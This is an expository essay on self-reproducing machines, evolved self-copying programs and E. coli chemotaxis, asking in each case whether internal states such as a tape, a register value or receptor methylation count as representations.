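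He imagined the machine in a pool where spare parts float in large numbers. About a dozen kinds of part would be enough, such as rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, and devices that weld or cut. The machine has four components:

- The constructor builds whatever machine a tape describes, using parts from the pool.
- The copier duplicates any tape, whatever is on it.
- The controller makes the other two work in the right order.
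- The tape describes the constructor, copier and controller.

*Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks edited and published in 1966 after von Neumann's death, includes a version in which the constructor uses up the tape it reads. Von Neumann had the copier turn one tape into two, but Burks points out that the parent then ends up without a tape. With three copies it works like this:

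| Step | What happens | Machines | Tapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | The copier turns the tape into three | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | The constructor reads one tape, uses it up and builds a second machine | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | The controller attaches one tape to the new machine and releases it | 2 | 2 |

Von Neumann's tape describes only the machine's other three components. If it also had to describe itself, it would have to contain a description of that description, and so on without end. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that because a description can't describe itself, the machine must both translate it and copy it. The copier gives the new machine its tape by duplicating the marks without acting on them. The design isn't circular either, because von Neumann specified the first three components to work with any tape, and only then chose a tape that describes them.

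Reproduction requires both copying the tape and using it for construction. A copier alone only produces more tape, while a constructor alone leaves its offspring with no code, as *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) points out, so the offspring cannot reproduce.

Von Neumann considered a machine that would examine another machine, list its parts and build a duplicate. He thought this would be harder than building from a description, because a machine's parts connect in all directions and it is difficult to keep track of which ones are already listed. He made an exception for a tape, because it is a single line, and let the copier work directly from the original.

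The tape also allows inherited change. Von Neumann suggested that reproduction should require the ability to pass on mutations, because growing crystals meet any simple definition of self-reproduction, though few people would say they reproduce. Suppose the tape describes an extra device, D, that plays no part in reproduction. A random change to the description of D gives the next machine a different device, and that machine passes the change on. A change to the description of the constructor, copier or controller usually makes the next generation sterile.

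Von Neumann later moved the design to a grid of cells with 29 possible states each, but never finished it. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, presented the first full implementation, which used 32 states per cell. The machine's body occupies 6,329 cells and its tape 145,315, and making one copy takes about 63 billion steps.

### A program that prints itself

A program whose output is its own text is called a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Here is a short one in the language Python:

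```
text = 'print("text =", repr(text)); print(text)'
print("text =", repr(text)); print(text)
```

The first line stores some text, which is the program's tape. The second line uses the text twice:

1. `print("text =", repr(text))` prints the text inside quotation marks, as a new first line. This is the copying use, and it gives the offspring a tape.
2. `print(text)` prints the same text without quotation marks, as a new second line. This is the constructing use, because a computer treats text without quotation marks as commands to carry out.

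The stored text describes only the second line, so it doesn't need to contain a quotation of itself. One can check von Neumann's claims about mutation by altering the program and running each output as the next program. In Python, anything after a # is a comment, which the computer ignores.

| Change to the original | Its offspring | The next generation |
|---|---|---|
| Add "# hi" to the end of the second line only | The original program, without the comment | The same |
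| Add "# hi" to the end of the stored text only | A program with the comment in both lines | The same, with the comment |
| Delete "repr" from the stored text only | A program that prints its text without quotation marks | A program that stops with an error |

A change to the working line disappears after one generation, but a change to the stored text persists in later copies unless it damages the means of copying.

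In this quine, constructing only means leaving out the quotation marks, because the description and the thing described are spelled the same way. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) describes a program in which constructing and copying are easier to tell apart. Its 27 instructions run on a simulated network of simple nerve-like units. Twenty decode a description and write out what it specifies, one rewinds the tape, and six copy the description without decoding it.

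### Whether the tape is a representation

There is a good case for calling von Neumann's tape a representation. It can describe a machine that doesn't exist yet, so what it stands for doesn't have to be present. The constructor also reads the tape instead of taking the parent apart and examining it, so the tape stands in for the machine during copying. This is close to the role that Ramsey requires a representation to play.

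But the same could be said of the cylinder in a music box. Its pins are arranged in the pattern of a tune and lift metal teeth that sound the notes. We can explain why the box plays the tune without supposing that the pins represent anything. If fixed rules turn each mark on a tape into a movement of the constructor, the tape may likewise be only a cause of what the constructor does.

In *Evolving Self-reference*, the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee (2012) uses the term "semantic closure", which *A Matter of Time* defines as a relation in which symbols help to construct the machinery that interprets them, and that machinery maintains and uses the symbols. A music box lacks semantic closure because its cylinder doesn't specify the teeth that play the tune. In a living cell, certain enzymes determine which amino acid each three-letter stretch of a gene leads to, and the cell makes those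 enzymes by reading the genes for them. If the enzymes were different, the same DNA could yield different proteins.

Clark, Hickinbotham and Stepney (2017), in *Semantic closure demonstrated by the evolution of a universal constructor architecture*, match the parts of a cell to von Neumann's design. DNA is the description, the enzyme polymerase is the copier, and the ribosome, which assembles proteins, is the constructor. Von Neumann's machine is semantically closed because its tape describes the constructor that reads the tape. The quine lacks this closure because its text contains no description of the Python interpreter that runs it.

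Semantic closure helps meet one requirement for representation, that the content not come from an outside interpreter. No engineer has to decide what a gene stands for if the cell builds its own means of reading genes. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2024), in *Closing the Loop*, go further and describe symbols as actively constructing and interpreting their own contexts. This overstates the symbols' role, since a gene stays passive while enzymes read it.

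Closure alone doesn't make a cause into a representation. The heat of a candle flame melts the wax that keeps the flame hot, but neither the heat nor the wax is about the other. Pattee seems to accept that something more is needed. *Life and Reference* quotes his remark that semantic information "by definition, is about something", and reports that he traces the functions coded in DNA to natural selection. This is awkward for von Neumann's machine, because if an engineer assembled the first one, its tape would have no history of selection, though it would work exactly like the tapes of its descendants.

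A representation must also be able to be wrong. If a random change alters the tape, the tape no longer matches the machine that carries it, so it is false as a description of that machine. But the constructor uses the tape only to build the next machine, which will match it. In the second row of the table above, the altered text doesn't match the line beneath it, but the program runs as usual and the two match again in its offspring. Nothing in the program makes the change a mistake about the parent rather than a correct plan for a different child.

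We could instead treat the tape as a set of commands. Then, if the constructor welds a girder in the wrong place, the error is the constructor's. Von Neumann suggested that the tape should at first list the building steps rather than the pieces and how they fit together. But nothing in his machine compares the finished offspring with the tape, so only an observer would notice the error. In cells, by contrast, many of the enzymes that copy DNA check each new letter against the old strand and remove letters that don't fit. The cell therefore applies a standard to its own copying, but only that the two strands match.

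The tape is therefore a better candidate for a representation than anything in a droplet or a glider, but only as a set of instructions. Even as instructions, it does not meet Ward's standard, because a state that represents grasping can produce a grasp through different movements, while the tape leads to the same steps whatever goes wrong.

Even if we call the tape a representation, it contains nothing about the machine's surroundings, such as where the spare parts are or whether any are left. In von Neumann's lectures of June 1948, the machine detects its surroundings with two probes that test each part that touches them, for example by checking whether the part passes on a signal, which a girder does not. The machine needs this information to build anything, and gets it from contact with the part rather than from the tape. A system could have a description of itself without knowledge of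 the world, or the reverse.

### How much the rules do

According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann wanted to know what a machine needs to evolve through inherited variation, not the simplest way to make a copy. In 1984 the computer scientist Christopher Langton dropped the requirement that the machine be able to build other things and got a far smaller self-copier. It occupies 86 cells of a grid, each with eight possible states, and takes 151 steps to copy itself.

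Langton's loop is a square ring with an arm. Signals circulate inside the ring, and each one divides in two where the ring meets the arm. One copy continues around the ring, and the other travels to the tip of the arm, where it makes the arm grow or turn left. After enough turns the arm runs into itself, closes to form a second ring with signals already inside, and separates from the first.

The ring copies the signals and the arm carries them out, so they are used in the same two ways as von Neumann's tape. But they amount to little more than "grow" and "turn left", and don't describe the walls of the ring, the junction, or what makes the tip respond. The rules of the grid supply all of that, so the loop reproduces without a separate description of its machinery.

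In some grids, the rules do all the copying. In one example, a single row of cells, a cell turns on if exactly one of its two neighbours was on at the previous step, and otherwise turns off. If the row starts empty except for an arrangement of four cells, after four steps it contains two copies of that arrangement, one four cells to the left of where it started and the other four cells to the right. This happens whatever the arrangement is, so the arrangement does nothing to bring it about.

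*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* concludes that a definition of self-reproduction must count the information that the rules supply. It also argues that a record of what happened can't distinguish construction from copying, because the two differ only in what would have happened under different conditions. Someone who watched von Neumann's machine reproduce once would need to try it with a different tape to find out that the tape determines what it builds.

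### Copiers from random bytes

Engineers designed the self-copiers described so far. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts them with self-copiers that nobody designed, such as those John Koza found among randomly generated programs. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google ran the best-known recent experiment of this kind, described in *Computational Life* (2024).

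Their main experiment began with a "soup" of 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long. The programs were written in BFF, a variant of the deliberately tiny language Brainfuck. Most byte values do nothing in BFF, and the rest are instructions for moving between bytes, changing or copying a byte, or repeating a section. The computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, and ran the result as one 128-byte program. It then cut that program in half and put both halves back in the soup. The programs could overwrite themselves and each other, and random mutations also changed some bytes. The researchers set no task and gave no reward for copying.

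Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of the runs. The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the soup's contents, since copies compress much further than random bytes. Only about 3 in 1,000 short runs had a takeover, so the random starting programs rarely included a copier that spread quickly. Mutation wasn't necessary, because copiers took over in about half of the runs without it. Copiers also emerged in the language Forth and in code for the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s, but not in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction.

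One copier's loop read bytes from the start of the joined tape and wrote them backwards from the far end, so its partner received the program in reverse. The reversed copy still worked because the program was a palindrome.

The computer runs the copier's bytes as instructions, and the copier's loop copies those same bytes. The program contains no quoted text or plan of itself. This is possible because it is already a line of symbols, the only kind of object that von Neumann's copier could duplicate directly. A separate description is useful when the body isn't a line. Inherited change doesn't require a separate description either, since offspring inherit mutations in parts of the program that aren't needed for copying, as happens with RNA.

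Rocha (2001), in *Evolution with Material Symbol Systems*, argues that evolution without a limit on what can arise needs symbols, and that these symbols must specify bodies which then organise themselves materially. The soup doesn't contradict this. Its programs have no bodies apart from their code, and *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that they depend on a fixed interpreter. They can't change how the computer reads an instruction, so they lack semantic closure.

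### Finding a copier and spreading it

*Computational Life* presented interaction between programs as an effective way to find self-copiers. In July 2026 some of the same researchers revised this view in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They developed a test for individual copiers, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover. They run a program with a partner of random bytes, then run the resulting copy with a new partner, for five generations in all. They repeat this several times and count how many of the 64 bytes consistently survive. If at least 48 do, the program counts as a self-copier.

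They then compared the soup with simply generating programs at random:

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
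| The same, but with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, so reading and writing positions that start 64 bytes apart line up with the starts of the two programs. At the rate in the first row, only about one random soup in 220 would initially contain a self-copier. This fits the rarity of takeovers in the short runs, although the two studies used somewhat different versions of BFF.

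The soup still beats untuned random bytes by a factor of about six. The faster random searches rely on the researchers' choice of which bytes to favour, and the one in the last row also relies on their knowledge of how copying works. But Knierim and colleagues also found a copier without generating whole programs afresh. They changed each byte with a probability of 1 in 200 at each step, using the best of these mixtures, and found the first copier after about 1.9 million programs. Their conclusion that interaction isn't an unusually powerful search method seems justified.

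Copiers still need interaction to spread, since a program that never interacts with another has nowhere to write a copy. In another experiment, Knierim and colleagues cancelled interactions that would have assembled longer strings from previously copied pieces. Self-copiers still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over. So copiers don't have to develop gradually from simpler ones, and a takeover doesn't necessarily mean that any program has improved.

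### Programs that respond to a cue

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, gave the programs a task besides copying. They used 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes, divided among 32 groups. Each group had its own polynomial to calculate, such as a square or a cube with some constants. A program that gave correct answers on three test inputs became more likely to interact with another program, but the system never copied it, so its solution spread only if it could copy itself.

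The first copiers to take over moved two bytes at a time, using a chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes of the program. This left no room for calculation, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Copiers built around a single instruction that moves a whole block of memory later replaced them. These needed only a few bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks rose again. The compact copiers also took over when there were no tasks, partly because they survive mutations better, but the replacement was slower. Selection improved the copying mechanism in these programs, whereas mutations usually ruin von Neumann's constructor and copier.

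The researchers also penalised slow calculation. For a program that passed the test after an average of k steps, the chance of interacting was

p = 1 − C × k/512

where C sets the size of the penalty. With C at 0.7, a program that takes 256 steps has a 65% chance, and one that stops after 64 steps has a 91% chance. Most programs evolved to stop once they had the answer. In a minority of runs, they also evolved to behave differently during tests and interactions. A storage location called register D holds the test input, a number from 0 to 15, during a test, and always holds 0 at the start of an interaction. Some programs stopped early only if D wasn't 0, and others used D to skip their copying instructions during tests.

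This is the closest any of these programs comes to representing its surroundings. The value in D indicates which situation the program is in, and the program acts on that value, which can be wrong. One test input in sixteen is 0, and the program then carries on as if it were in an interaction and may waste steps. Someone who, like Sprevak, defends treating detectors as representations could call D a simple representation of being tested. On Ramsey's stricter view, D is a relay, like the firing pin of a gun, because a non-zero value just sends the program down a different branch. The program doesn't keep the value for later or combine it with anything else to work out where it is. The cue also doesn't involve a self-description, because these programs have none.

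### Whether the programs maintain themselves

The bytes of a program in one of these soups stay the same until a mutation or another program changes them, and they would stay the same indefinitely if someone paused the computer. The program isn't precarious in the way a flame or a cell is, because none of its bytes depends on the others to persist. Von Neumann's machine doesn't maintain itself either. He deliberately left out fuel and energy, and his girders would remain in place if the machine stopped.

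A kind of program is a better candidate for self-maintenance. In the runs by Cicala and colleagues, each program had a 1 in 64 chance per epoch of having one of its bytes replaced at random, and neighbours could overwrite it at any time. A kind that never copied itself would soon disappear. A kind that has filled its surroundings with copies is much safer, because an overwriting neighbour will probably be of the same kind, and may even replace a damaged program with an intact one. But the damaged program does nothing to cause its replacement, and the neighbour would overwrite a healthy program in the same way. The lineage is what persists, and as with RNA, selection explains its fit to its conditions.

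The few programs that use register D adjust their behaviour within a single lifetime, which an RNA strand in Spiegelman's tubes could not do. This isn't adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense, because the programs don't act to keep themselves in existence. D indicates whether a program is in a test or an interaction, but not whether it has mutated or is about to be overwritten, and no program was reported to respond to either danger. Stopping early improves a program's chances of interacting, and so of leaving copies, whatever condition the program is in.

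## E. coli: finding food by comparing now with a moment ago

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards higher concentrations of certain amino acids and sugars by comparing the concentration around it with the concentration a few seconds earlier. To do this, the cell must keep some trace of the earlier concentration, which biologists usually call a memory. Either this memory is also a representation, in which case even a bacterium represents part of its world, or an organism can find food without representing anything.

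### From receptor to motor

An *E. coli* cell has six to eight flagella, each a long, rigid filament with a motor at its base. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* describes how they work. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell forwards in a fairly straight run. When the motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, which leaves it facing a new direction. A run covers about 35 micrometres on average, well over ten times the length of the cell.

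The cell has little control over which way it faces after a tumble, but it can prolong a run or cut it short. When the concentration of an attractive chemical (an attractant) is rising, the cell tumbles less often. Runs towards the source therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell drifts up the gradient.

A larger cell could compare the concentrations at its two ends. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) explains that *E. coli* is too small for this, because random collisions with water molecules turn it before it could measure such a tiny difference reliably. These collisions can turn a swimming cell by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds, so a comparison with the distant past would be useless for judging its present course.

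Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found evidence that *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, compares concentrations over time. They suddenly switched the bacteria from one uniform concentration of attractant to another. The bacteria tumbled after a decrease and swam unusually smoothly after an increase, even though neither solution contained a gradient.

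*Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* sets out the chemistry behind this:

1. Attractant molecules bind to the outer parts of receptors in the cell's membrane.
2. The receptors change shape and make CheA, an enzyme attached to their inner ends, less active.
3. CheA normally adds phosphate to a small protein called CheY, so less CheY now carries phosphate.
4. CheY with phosphate makes the motors turn clockwise. With less of it around, the cell keeps running.
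5. Meanwhile, an enzyme called CheR adds small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors, and another called CheB removes them. Methyl groups make CheA more active. After a rise in attractant they build up until CheA is back at its usual activity.

The comparison works because methylation is much slower than the other steps. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues measured how quickly CheA recovered from small changes in one attractant, and took CheA's initial response time from earlier work (*E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, 2021). They later repeated the recovery measurement with another attractant (*Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, 2024).

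| Event | Typical time |
|---|---|
| CheA responds to a change in attractant | 0.05 seconds |
| Tumble | 0.1 seconds |
| Run | 1 second |
| Methylation brings CheA most of the way back | 7.4 or 9.9 seconds, depending on the attractant |

Binding therefore reflects the current concentration, while methylation still reflects the concentration several seconds ago. Segall, Block and Berg (1986, *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*) fixed cells to glass by a flagellum and watched how brief pulses of chemicals affected the direction the cells turned. The cells' behaviour depended on the difference between the concentration over the last second and the concentration over the three seconds before it. Mutants without working CheR and CheB responded normally to the last second but did not compare it with the earlier period. After a small step in concentration, they failed to adapt for as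 long as 12 seconds.

### Why the activity returns to the same level

Let A be the activity of CheA and m the level of methylation. In a model by Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler, CheR adds methyl groups at a steady rate r, whatever the receptors are doing, but CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate bA. So

dm/dt = r − bA

If we write k for b and A₀ for r/b, this becomes

dm/dt = k(A₀ − A)

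Once the cell has been in the same concentration long enough to settle, methylation stops changing. This means dm/dt is zero, which is possible only if A equals A₀. The concentration doesn't appear in the equation, so the activity returns to A₀ in any steady background, as long as the receptors have room for the methyl groups they need. Engineers call this integral feedback because m adds up, or integrates, all the past differences between A₀ and A.

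A₀ is the activity at which methyl groups come off as fast as they go on. Nothing in the cell stores A₀ or compares A with it. If a cell makes twice as much CheB, A₀ halves, but the activity still returns exactly to the new A₀. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which adaptation stayed precise despite large changes in the levels of the proteins. This is good evidence for integral feedback, because if exact adaptation depended on two opposing effects happening to be equally strong, changing the protein levels would upset that balance.

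This result requires that the rates of adding and removing methyl groups not depend on m. If methyl groups also fell off by themselves at a rate εm, the activity would settle at A₀ − εm/k, which is slightly lower in richer surroundings. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a cell.

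The 2021 measurements let us follow a small step in attractant. If we measure m by how much activity it restores, then for small changes, roughly,

A = A₀ + m − 1.73 ln(c/c₀)

where c is the concentration and c₀ the background to which the cell had adapted, with m counted from its level there. Suppose A₀ is 0.4 and the concentration suddenly rises by 10% and stays there. Since 1.73 × ln(1.1) is about 0.165, the activity drops to 0.235. From then on, k is about 0.1 per second, and the remaining shortfall is 0.165e^(−t/9.9):

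| Seconds after the step | Activity A | Added methylation m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 0.340 | 0.105 |
| 20 | 0.378 | 0.143 |
| 60 | 0.400 | 0.165 |

After a step increase in attractant, the cell tumbles less at first, then gradually more often, until after a minute it behaves as it did before. The only lasting difference is that its methylation has risen exactly enough to cancel the effect of the extra attractant.

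If the concentration keeps rising, so that ln c increases by s every second, methylation rises too but never catches up, and the activity settles below A₀ by 1.73 × 9.9 × s, or about 17s. So integral feedback hides the concentration but leaves a signal proportional to how fast ln c is changing. Andrews, Yi and Iglesias (2006), in *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, suggest that exact adaptation may simply be a consequence of reliable sensing over time. A thermostat is meant to keep a room at its set temperature, but *E. coli* gains nothing from keeping CheA at A₀ and navigates by the departures from it.

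### What the integrator models

In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle. Roughly, a controller that completely cancels every disturbance of a certain kind, and still does so when the parts of the system change slightly, must contain a copy of whatever process generates such disturbances. For a disturbance w, the copies look like this:

| Disturbance | Rule that generates it | What the controller must contain |
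|---|---|---|
| Constant | dw/dt = 0 | An integrator |
| Steady rise | d²w/dt² = 0 | Two integrators in a row |
| Regular oscillation | d²w/dt² = −ω²w | An oscillator with the same frequency |

To cancel a constant disturbance, a controller has to keep pushing back after the error has disappeared. An integrator can do this because its value stays constant when the error is zero, following the same rule as the disturbance. A controller that pushes back in proportion to the error can't, because it stops pushing when the error is gone. If its push were nine times the remaining error, a tenth of the original disturbance would remain forever. According to Quanta Magazine (2019), an old theorem says that only integral feedback, of the three standard kinds, corrects such errors completely.

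In *E. coli*, methylation is the integrator and the background concentration is the disturbance. The internal model principle requires an internal state that changes in a particular way, so it is stricter than Conant and Ashby's theorem, which a paperweight could satisfy. But the model in *E. coli* amounts to the assumption that the concentration will stay as it is. It contains nothing about where food is, what the attractant is or why the concentration might change. The cell also navigates only when this assumption is wrong. With a second integrator, it would also cancel steady rises and eventually stop responding to them.

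### Reading the controller as a believer

Control theorists and cognitive scientists may not mean the same thing by "internal model". In control theory, a controller's states change in step with the states of what it models, while in much of cognitive science, a model is a set of beliefs that a system updates on evidence. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, prove that whenever a controller has a model in the principle's sense, an observer can also interpret the controller as updating beliefs.

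They trace the usual abstract version of the principle to four assumptions:

- The environment follows its own rules, and nothing the controller does affects it. The controller observes the state of whatever it regulates, which engineers call the plant.
- Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
- Once it is there, changes in the controller no longer depend on the plant.
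- Each state of the environment then goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

Baltieri and colleagues find the last assumption hard to justify in practice. Without it, they can still show that the controller has a model, but of the whole system, including the controller itself. They also consider the third assumption strong. If there is noise and the target allows some margin, a controller must keep reacting to stay within that margin.

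An observer can attribute beliefs to the controller in such a model by listing the outside states that correspond to each of its states, as in the belief map of Virgo and colleagues. When an *E. coli* cell has fully adapted to a uniform solution, each methylation level corresponds to one concentration, so an observer can say that the cell believes the concentration is c. A moment later the methylation level is unchanged, so the attributed belief is also unchanged and still true.

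Beliefs of this kind are odd because observations don't affect how they change over time, and because the beliefs that go with different states never overlap. The thermostat described earlier has overlapping beliefs, and its changes of state depend on its readings, so it has a model in the sense of Virgo and colleagues but not in the sense of the internal model principle.

*E. coli* meets the assumptions only when it isn't navigating. As Mattingly and colleagues point out, a cell in a fixed gradient creates the changes in concentration by swimming, so the "disturbance" isn't independent of the cell. CheA's activity also fluctuates at random, and methylation keeps responding to it. The belief reading works best for a cell in a uniform solution, where memory is of no use to it.

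Even if an observer found a broader, consistent interpretation that covered the swimming cell, it wouldn't show that methylation is about the attractant outside the cell. Virgo et al. (2021), whose definition Baltieri and colleagues use, note in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* that an interpretation's consistency depends only on the system's internal dynamics, not on its actual surroundings.

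### How much the cell finds out

We can attribute beliefs to a cell in this way without knowing how well it can distinguish better directions from worse ones. Mattingly and colleagues measured that ability in bits. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers, such as whether the concentration is rising or falling.

In the 2021 study they tracked swimming cells, and separately measured CheA's activity in cells fixed in place. They gave the fixed cells ten small increases and ten small decreases in attractant to measure the response, and recorded the activity in a constant background to measure the noise. They combined these results to estimate how much information about the changing concentration reaches CheA. Their fitted formulas give these figures:

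| Rise in log concentration per millimetre | Information, bits per second | Average speed up the gradient, micrometres per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (about 10%) | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 (about 22%) | 0.009 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 (about 49%) | 0.035 | 1.72 |

A cell would need about one bit of information per run, or one bit per second, to distinguish a rising concentration from a falling one before each tumble. It gets at most a few hundredths of that. A simple calculation from the measurements shows why. In the shallowest gradient, a cell swimming straight up at 20 micrometres per second meets a 0.2% rise in concentration in one second, which lowers the activity by about 0.0035. In that second, random fluctuations typically change the activity by about 0.04, roughly ten times as much.

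Even very poor information is useful over many runs. A hint that is right 56% of the time carries about 0.01 bits. Someone who bet on coin tosses with such hints would often lose but come out ahead in the long run. Mattingly and colleagues calculated the highest speed any run-and-tumble swimmer could reach with a given amount of information, and found that *E. coli* uses the little information it gathers well enough to reach about 66% of that speed.

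In their 2024 study, Mattingly and colleagues asked why E. coli gathers so little information. Howard Berg and Edward Purcell had shown in 1977 that the random arrival of molecules limits how accurately any cell can sense a chemical, and they argued that bacteria come close to this limit. Mattingly and colleagues calculated how much information the arrivals carry. At a concentration of one micromolar, about 120,000 molecules of the attractant aspartate reach the cell's sensor every second. In shallow gradients, the information in CheA's activity was at most about 1.4% of what the arrivals would allow. It reached about 10% in the steepest gradient they considered, because even a poor sensor can do fairly well there.

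Kamino (2026), in *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*, repeats the finding that the cells encode about a hundredth of the available information, and attributes the loss to noise inside the cell. Berg and Purcell had shown that a cell could in principle sense well enough, but not that *E. coli* comes near the limit. Mattingly and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the shortfall. The cell has to work over a wide range of concentrations and detect many chemicals with the same cluster of receptors. A better sensor might use too much energy. Groups of migrating bacteria also create steep gradients by eating the attractant as they go, and a poor sensor may be enough in these gradients.

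In *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026), Endres doubts that the low figure means poor navigation. He argues that noise makes some runs too long and others too short, and that in shallow gradients these errors cancel out in the average speed. The argument assumes that the errors are independent and that responses are small and proportional to the signal. He contrasts *E. coli* with the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, whose much larger cells choose a direction by comparing concentrations across their bodies, so noise sends them the wrong way.

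These claims are compatible. Noise may not slow down a cell that responds to gradients with a given strength, but it limits how strongly the cell can usefully respond. A cell with less noise could respond more strongly and climb the gradient faster. A hundred times more information would bring only a modest gain, because the maximum speed grows with the square root of the information. In simulations described in Endres's earlier commentary, an ideal cell that used all the information climbed only a few times faster than a real one.

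### Attractants that are no use as food

In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler placed thin glass tubes of various chemicals in liquid full of *E. coli* and counted the bacteria that swam into each tube. *Bacterial Chemotaxis in an Optical Trap* credits this method with first establishing that bacteria have specific receptors that affect how they swim. Adler reported in 1969 that the attraction didn't depend on the chemical's use as food:

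- *E. coli* swam towards some chemicals it couldn't metabolise, such as D-fucose, which resembles the sugar galactose.
- Mutants that could no longer metabolise galactose still swam towards it.
- Some chemicals that *E. coli* metabolises well, such as glycerol, didn't attract it.

So the receptors respond to a molecule's shape, regardless of what the molecule later does for the cell. In the 2021 study, the cells used their information efficiently to move towards methyl-aspartate, a modified amino acid that *E. coli* can't metabolise.

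The behaviour therefore tracks a proxy for what the cell needs. The proxy is good outside a laboratory because aspartate is food and often occurs with other food. Mattingly and colleagues cite evidence that chemotaxis helps bacteria compete where food is unevenly spread, which explains why selection would preserve it. But the pathway doesn't detect whether following the attractant benefits the cell. The simulated cell that steers by its metabolism would not respond to methyl-aspartate.

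A real cell's needs can influence where it goes and how much it swims, even though they don't determine whether methyl-aspartate attracts it. *E. coli* has another receptor, Aer, which responds to the processes that supply the cell's energy and helps guide it towards oxygen. The cell also puts more of its resources into swimming when poor food makes it grow slowly.

Adler's findings are compatible with calling *E. coli* an agent under Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, because those conditions allow an agent's behaviour to fail. A cell that leaves a supply of sugar to follow methyl-aspartate fails by a standard that comes from its own need to survive, not from what the experimenter wanted.

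### Whether methylation represents the past

The argument for a representation starts from the fact that the cell's behaviour depends on an earlier concentration that no longer exists. Only something present in the cell now can affect its motors now, so something in the cell must stand in for the earlier concentration, and methylation does. In the equation for activity above, the present concentration is weighed against the methylation term, m. The mutants studied by Segall and colleagues can't adjust their methylation and can't compare past and present concentrations, so methylation's role as a stand-in is part of the explanation of how the cell finds food. This is close to what Ramsey requires of a representation.

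Methylation also outlasts what it stands for, since it stays high for several seconds after the attractant has gone. It can arguably be wrong, too. If CheR works a little too fast in an even solution, the receptors gain too many methyl groups and the cell tumbles more, as it would if the concentration had fallen.

Many biologists describe bacteria in cognitive terms. *Bacterial memory in antibiotic resistance evolution and nanotechnology in evolutionary biology* describes *E. coli* as "memorizing" patterns in its surroundings, and *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* treats robust adaptation as a feature of microbial "intelligence". These words are convenient, but people also use "memory" for mattress foam, so the word alone doesn't show that a bacterium represents anything.

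The case against a representation is that the chemistry fully explains the behavior without one. Attractant and methyl groups push the same receptor in opposite directions, and the receptor's activity is the result. The cell doesn't look up an old and a new concentration and subtract one from the other. Many audio amplifiers contain a capacitor that works in much the same way. Its charge slowly adjusts to the average voltage of the recent past, so it blocks a steady voltage and lets changes through. The equation for its charge has the same form as the one for methylation, and engineers can explain the amplifier without saying that the capacitor represents the past.

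It is also unclear what methylation would represent. If it represents the present concentration, it is wrong after every change, and the cell needs that error to detect the change. The past concentration is therefore a better candidate. But methylation follows the receptors' past activity, which temperature and acidity also affect. It could equally be called a record of that activity, or an instruction to tumble more.

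The capacitor is a serious problem for the argument from standing in. Anything that holds a past value for comparison with the present one stands in for the past, whether it is in an amplifier or a bacterium. A defender of the argument can accept that the capacitor represents past voltage, but then representations are very common. Or they can also require that the comparison matter to the system itself, as it does for *E. coli*. This requirement explains why errors in methylation are bad for the cell, but it doesn't give methylation any new role in how the cell works.

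Still, methylation is a stronger candidate for a representation than the surface tension of a droplet or the catalyst in the simulated cell, because the cell finds food only by comparing methylation with present conditions. If it is a representation, it is a very limited one, holding roughly one quantity for each type of receptor and covering the last few seconds. The cell can't use it to return to a place it has left and, as Endres notes, doesn't explicitly estimate the direction of the gradient.

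### An agent that need not represent

Some philosophers and biologists think *E. coli* can be an agent whether or not it represents anything. Djedovic (2020), in *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation*, defines agents by their goals, their repertoire of possible actions, and what their surroundings offer them, or "affordances". An agent pursues its goals by favouring some actions over others in response to affordances. Simple agents respond to affordances directly, while cognitive agents can also take the world to be a certain way regardless of how it really is. For example, a person might stay indoors because they wrongly think it is raining. Djedovic thinks that representation depends on this ability. On this view, minds are a sophisticated kind of agency, and a bacterium is an agent that doesn't have a mind.

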